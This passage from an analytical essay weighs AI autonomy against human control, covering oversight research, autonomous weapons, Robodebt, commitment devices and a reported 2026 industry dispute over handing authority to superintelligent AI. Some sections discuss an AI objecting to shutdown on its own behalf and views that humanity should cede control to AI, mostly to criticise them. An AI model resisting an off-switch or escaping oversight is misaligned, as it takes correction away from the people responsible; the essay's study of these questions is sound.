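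In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) identify three practices for overseeing agents: auditing their work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. All three can rely on software. A log makes auditing possible, an alarm draws a monitor's attention, and a limit prevents the agent from causing problems until somebody can steer it.

Some designs have measured benefits. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing the machine's recommendation. Explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when they made checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. In the randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists supervising a medical AI system noticed most of its fabrications, and together they made fewer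 errors overall.

Automatic tests also helped the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, who readily identified a defect when a failed test drew attention to it. A failed test also seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Feedback may have had a longer effect. After participants saw how their first three programs had actually performed, their success with hidden defects rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the increase.

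These results count against any claim that task autonomy must erode control, but people still have to supervise the safeguards. A company that relies on an automatic check will probably stop reading the commands, and then nobody may notice if the check fails. OpenAI's automatic shutdown had presumably seemed dependable until it was needed. Even a safeguard that works has gaps. For example, a spending limit won't stop the shop's software from ordering a reasonable quantity of the wrong flour.

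### How far the argument holds

The second premise has the best support, at least for people who approve many similar outputs from a machine that is usually right. Several experiments in different fields found that these people miss a large share of the machine's errors, and the reviewer's arithmetic explains why even good reviewers may make little difference. The evidence that people lose their skills is much weaker. The Patriot incidents show that people can lose control in practice while keeping formal authority. They also show that an organisation can regain control if it is willing to give up what the machine was doing for it.

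None of this research follows an organisation from when it first delegates tasks to when it has a system nobody can correct, so the conclusion depends on combining findings about radiologists, programmers and soldiers. It is reasonable to expect more task autonomy to weaken control where people respond by approving more outputs in the same time. That expectation is much less reasonable where they use the time saved to set limits, test the system and examine the cases that matter.

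An organisation can test whether its approval step works as a check by occasionally inserting a known error into the work, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how often reviewers catch it. If they catch one in seven, the approval step is close to a formality, and the organisation should look for another way to keep control.

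## What each kind of autonomy is valued for

Organisations usually let machines act without approval to gain benefits such as speed, lower costs or work at hours when no employee is available. But some of the benefits people claim for autonomous machines come from good advice, which a machine can give without acting on it.

### Benefits by field

| Field | What a recommendation already provides | What needs action without approval |
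|---|---|---|
| War | Faster sorting of sensor data, lists of possible targets | Hitting a missile within seconds, steering after jamming cuts the link |
| Medicine | More accurate and consistent diagnoses | Results and renewals when no doctor is available |
| Administration | A ranking that puts urgent cases first | Deciding more cases than the staff could read |
| Software | Plans, drafts and bug reports | Hours of writing, testing and correcting code unattended |

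In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links of attack drones, and pilots often lose contact just before the drone reaches its target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army might then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These are rough estimates from a fast-changing war, but even a much smaller gain would help an army short of drones. Often the pilot has chosen the target before losing the link, so an army can get much of this benefit without letting software select targets.

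Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in February 2026 that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their enemies used such weapons first, as Mills reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 2026). In this argument, the weapons are valuable because they let a democracy keep up with an enemy, so the case for them would be much weaker if a treaty reliably stopped both sides from building them.

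In medicine, a diagnostic program that works without a doctor can improve access to care, most of all for patients with no doctor nearby. Accuracy alone doesn't require this autonomy, because a doctor can read the program's advice. Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI eye test at their usual clinic or to a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the test, but only 22% of the others saw a specialist within six months. Part of the gain came from having a camera in the clinic. A distant specialist could have read the pictures later, but the patients would have had to wait for the result.

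Administrators value autonomy because it lets them handle more cases. Australia's welfare agency used to investigate about 20,000 suspected overpayments a year, and staff often asked employers for pay records. In 2016 it automated most of this work in a scheme known as Robodebt, and was soon starting about 20,000 cases a week. The software spread people's annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for many who had worked irregularly. The government later agreed to refund more than A$700 million. A program could have listed suspicious cases just as quickly and left employees to check each one. The agency saved money by leaving out those checks, which might have revealed the mistake much earlier.

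Programmers benefit a good deal from AI recommendations. Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how much of the code a person read before accepting it. A programmer who reviews every change still saves the time it would have taken to write it. Letting the agent run unattended helps most when it can test its own work, and the risk is small if it works on a disposable copy of the code.

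### An off-switch that costs nothing

Far fewer people want a machine to be beyond control. Those who would accept a free, perfectly reliable off-switch that only they could use are putting up with the lack of control for the sake of something else, rather than valuing it in itself.

A navy would accept losing contact with an underwater drone if that were the only way to get a map of the seabed beneath Arctic ice. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so the drone has to work without instructions for days. The navy values the map, not the loss of contact. This is a good argument for a survey drone, but if the drone carries a weapon, the crew of a fishing boat bears some of the risk without having agreed to it. The argument also justifies being out of contact only while contact is impossible, so it wouldn't justify keeping a drone submerged for days if it could surface once a day to receive orders.

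### Impartiality and commitment

People who don't trust one another sometimes want a machine that nobody can influence. Lottery players, for example, don't want the organisers to be able to choose the winning balls. But the organisers can still stop the machine if it jams, and the players have no reason to mind as long as stopping it doesn't help anyone win. Impartiality therefore requires only that people with a stake in the result can't influence it, so the machine can remain under human control.

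A commitment can require more. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up their own options. Suppose a country would gain g from attacking its rival and lose L if the rival retaliated, and let p be the chance of retaliation. The attack is worth, on average:

g − p × L

If an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 from retaliation, attacking isn't worthwhile when the chance of retaliation is above 10%. Its rival may have trouble convincing anyone that the chance is that high, because retaliation would no longer save the rival's cities. A machine that retaliates automatically and can't be stopped would raise the chance almost to 100%. The rival's government would refuse an off-switch, even a free one, because the attacker might hope that somebody would use it. The lack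 of human control makes the threat credible, but the government values it only as a means of preventing an attack.

But the machine might respond to an attack that hasn't happened. American computers nearly led people to do this in 1980. If there is a 2% chance each year of a false alarm that would trigger the machine, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. In the example, the government needed only to get p above 10%, so raising it to near-certainty would add little safety at an enormous risk. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered fully automatic nuclear retaliation but chose a system that left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

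Similar problems have arisen with commitments about money. In 2016 investors put their savings into the DAO, a fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network, partly because no manager could change its rules. An attacker then used a flaw in the program to take about $50 million. Most of Ethereum's users agreed to rewrite the shared record and return the money, while a minority kept the original record on principle. Many people who had valued an unchangeable program evidently valued it less after the loss.

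### Letting the better judge decide

Mills describes another argument, which supporters often illustrate with self-driving cars. It can be put in three steps:

1. In some kinds of decision, AI judges better than people do.
2. People who can overrule it will spoil more good decisions than they rescue bad ones.
3. It would therefore be better if they couldn't overrule it.

Evidence for the first step comes from driving. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless journeys with a benchmark for human drivers. They estimated that crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths were 85% less frequent.

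The second step depends on how well people choose when to intervene. Let e be the machine's error rate, q the share of its errors that people correct, and f the share of its good decisions that they wrongly reverse. If all mistakes cost the same, overruling helps only when:

e × q > (1 − e) × f

If a machine errs in 1% of cases and people correct half of those errors, they still do more harm than good if they also reverse more than about one in 200 of its good decisions. As machines improve, people must reverse an even smaller share of good decisions for their corrections to help overall, so supporters of machines operating beyond human control have a serious point.

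But some mistakes do far more harm than others. If a faulty update made every car in a city ignore red lights, an off-switch would prevent far more harm than years of needless stops had caused. In ordinary cases, people have good reason to defer to a machine with better judgment, and perhaps to keep the switch away from nervous passengers, but this doesn't justify making the machine impossible to stop. Even someone who cares only about good results should accept an off-switch controlled by competent people.

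People also need an agreed standard before they can say that one decision-maker is better than another. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, but people disagree about how to divide a hospital's budget, so a good driving record doesn't show who should divide it. According to Mills, Amodei himself has said that people will often want to make a decision themselves, even when AI would decide better.

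### Machines that set their own goals

A machine with moral standing might object to the off-switch on its own behalf. The argument for giving it a right to govern itself begins with the claim that a machine could have moral autonomy, which Totschnig (2020) defends in *Fully Autonomous AI*. He opposes the common view that a rational machine would never change its final goal. The reasoning behind that view is that a machine that changed its goal would be less likely to achieve the original one. On that view, an AI told to make paper clips might turn the whole universe into paper clips.

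Totschnig replies that a machine's goal depends on how it understands the world. It is unclear whether a bent piece of wire is still a paper clip if there is nobody left to use it and no paper left to hold together. More precise instructions would only postpone the problem, since even the definition of a metre relies on the scientific concepts of light, a vacuum and a second. As the machine learned more, it might understand its goal in ways its makers never expected.

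He adds that an AI with a general understanding of the world would know that goals need justification, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid by values it recognised, much as people sometimes change the direction of their lives. Today's self-driving cars can't do this, he says, because their knowledge is limited to road traffic. He concludes that people need not fear a paper clip machine, but also can't hope for a superhuman AI that stays under their control.

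The point about justification is incomplete, because an AI might understand how people justify goals without caring whether its own goal is justified. A historian can likewise understand the code of honour behind duelling without feeling any duty to fight a duel. The point about meaning is more convincing, but a machine that reinterprets its instructions in surprising ways may just be hard to control, rather than self-governing in Kant's sense.

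Segerdahl (2022), a philosopher at Uppsala University, suspects that philosophers on both sides of this debate treat projecting a human self-image onto future AI as a norm, and argue only about which image to project. In his view, those who expect fixed goals imagine today's machines, while their critics imagine general human intelligence. He admits that this impression may be wrong, and it doesn't refute Totschnig, but it is a useful warning because nobody has met the kind of mind they are arguing about.

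Even if Totschnig is right, he shows at most that a machine could choose its own goals. He doesn't claim that it would then have a right to pursue them, which would require the further premise that anyone able to govern themselves should be free to do so. People accept something like this about adults, but adults must still obey laws, and the police may stop them. A machine with the same standing might have a strong claim not to be switched off on a whim, but it would have no claim to be beyond everyone's control, since no citizen has one. People who support such a right for machines value self-government for its own sake, unlike the navy, the nuclear planners or those who admire a better judge.

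### What people want from human control

The most obvious use of human control is to correct errors, including errors in what people asked for. A city might ask software to keep traffic moving, then find that it has made the streets unpleasant to walk in. The software may be working perfectly, but the residents now want something else. Control helps only if someone uses it well, and a tired employee approving hundreds of requests may not.

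Control also helps keep someone answerable. Compensation closes only part of the responsibility gap, because many victims also want to hear from a person who could have acted differently. An Australian royal commission could question the ministers and officials behind Robodebt because they had designed and approved the scheme, although nobody had approved each notice. A person can be answerable without approving every decision, but only if they had real power over the system.

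Democratic legitimacy is a reason for people to keep control even over a machine that makes no mistakes. A citizen who loses a vote on taxes can accept the result because she took part and may win next time. She has no such reason to accept a tax rate set by a machine, even if the rate is better. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei compares the question to old arguments about autocracy. He holds that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination.

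Democracies already give important decisions to bodies that voters can't overrule, such as independent central banks, but a legislature created those banks and can change their powers. Legitimacy seems to require that the public can take authority back, even if it doesn't approve each decision. By that standard, a government could legitimately let machines perform many tasks independently, but not let them operate beyond human control.

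### Dignity

Some opponents of autonomous weapons think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person even if it makes no mistakes and someone is answerable. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, made this argument in a 2013 report and later writings. On this view, killing can respect a person's dignity only if somebody recognises the target as a human being and considers whether the death is necessary. A machine can't do either, so it treats the person as an object that matches a description.

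Critics reply that war has rarely met this standard. An artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider the people there individually, and a soldier may kill out of hatred. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that it makes little difference to victims' dignity whether a person controls the weapon that kills them. Defenders can answer that the artillery crew at least decided to fire at that place and time. But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon also makes a decision, and may know more about its likely targets than the crew knows about theirs.

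The dignity argument is hardest to defend if autonomous weapons turn out to kill fewer civilians. Its defenders would then have to accept more deaths so that machines don't make the decision to kill, which many of those at risk would presumably refuse. Amanda Sharkey, who opposes such weapons, advised campaigners in 2019 not to rely on dignity alone. That seems wise, although the argument still explains why many people find a machine's decision to kill worse than a fatal accident with the same machine.

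Similar objections apply to automated judgement in court. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. The argument from dignity may be stronger here than in war, because a defendant is still alive to explain herself and can reasonably want someone to listen. But few drivers feel degraded by an automatic speeding fine, because it depends on a measurement and involves little judgement of the person. In both war and court, the objection is to task autonomy in a particular decision. An off-switch wouldn't address it, because a person who could have intervened may not have thought about the victim or defendant at all.

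### Delegation and people's own autonomy

Another worry is that people will become less autonomous as machines become more so. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) divides human autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that people's beliefs and values are their own, not the result of manipulation. Agency means that they can act on those beliefs and have meaningful options. A recommendation system that exploits someone's weaknesses threatens authenticity. People have less agency if they lose opportunities or freedoms, if software overrides their wishes for their own good, or if they delegate so many decisions that they lose the ability to make them.

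Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems?*, denies that one kind of autonomy must grow at the expense of the other. In her example, Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to do the shopping and choose what he likes. Sarah keeps her autonomy because she delegates the task voluntarily and knowingly. Everyone depends on other people, and on things like electricity, so her dependence on John is a problem only if it is illegitimate. Prunkl accepts that autonomous systems can harm people's autonomy, for example by refusing them loans, but attributes the harm to how people design and use the systems.

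This argument is convincing about task autonomy. A film recommendation can manipulate a viewer who makes every final choice herself, while a dishwasher that works alone threatens nobody's values. But Prunkl describes autonomous systems as operating "independently from or without the control of human operators", which covers both senses, and her example fits only task autonomy, because Sarah can phone John and tell him to come home. If she had handed over all her future shopping and could never take it back, her original consent would be much less reassuring, because she would have lost a choice she used to have. There may therefore be a real trade-off for systems beyond human control, though a small one if they only handle groceries.

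Consent also protects only the person who gives it. A bank may freely choose to delegate its lending decisions, but the applicants never agreed to this. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls propose that humans should remain free to choose which decisions to delegate, and to reverse that choice. Prunkl notes that "humans" could mean users, operators, citizens or everybody. Each meaning would place very different demands on the design of a system.

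### The November 2026 dispute

In late 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described in an October lecture a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone at a large AI lab who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity. He didn't prefer this outcome but feared that the alternative was everyone's death.

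On 25 November, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees were more positive. People familiar with discussions at the company told her these employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Supporters reason that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

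Rival executives had already objected to such ideas without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that offering people a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if they would lose all agency, control and voice in the future. Both men were worried about people losing the power to direct society, which is close to AI operating beyond human control, and were not objecting to agents that finish long tasks by themselves.

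Amodei answered Mills's report the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will and, Castro reports, distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task from start to finish. He called letting AI govern society "a terrible idea", according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), quotes him as saying that letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". But he thought some uses might have to slow or stop to protect jobs. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about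 the slogans.

The phrase "surrender free will" made the argument harder to follow because it concerns people's moral autonomy. Someone who lets a car drive them to work gives up no more free will than Sarah did. The employees' reported view combines both senses of machine autonomy. Their example of self-driving cars concerns performing tasks independently, but people might be unable to recover authority they no longer try to keep, leaving machines beyond their control.

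Amodei's distinction is clearer, but it doesn't quite separate the two senses either. Software that set a town's parking rules would be governing, but it would still be under control if the council could repeal the rules overnight. An agent writing a program would only be completing a task, but it could be beyond control if nobody knew where it was running. Some of his earlier remarks are also hard to classify. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI, which might mean letting it fly an aircraft or run a health service. The Straits Times notes that his reply did not address his previous remarks. Axios stood by its report.

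The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) raises a different objection in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such powerful AI at all, and that Amodei and other executives have already decided this for everyone else. Lovely is confident that the public would vote against building it. Nobody has tested this, but the objection to the procedure doesn't depend on how the vote would go. The public has less control than Amodei suggests when he talks about democratic governance if it can only adjust a technology after companies have built it.

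The two kinds of autonomy Amodei distinguishes overlap when the task is to build the next AI. He gave writing software as an example of a task, but he also warned that if AI builds new generations of AI too autonomously, their abilities could grow faster than people can control. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously", and that limits may be necessary, but he did not say where they should be.
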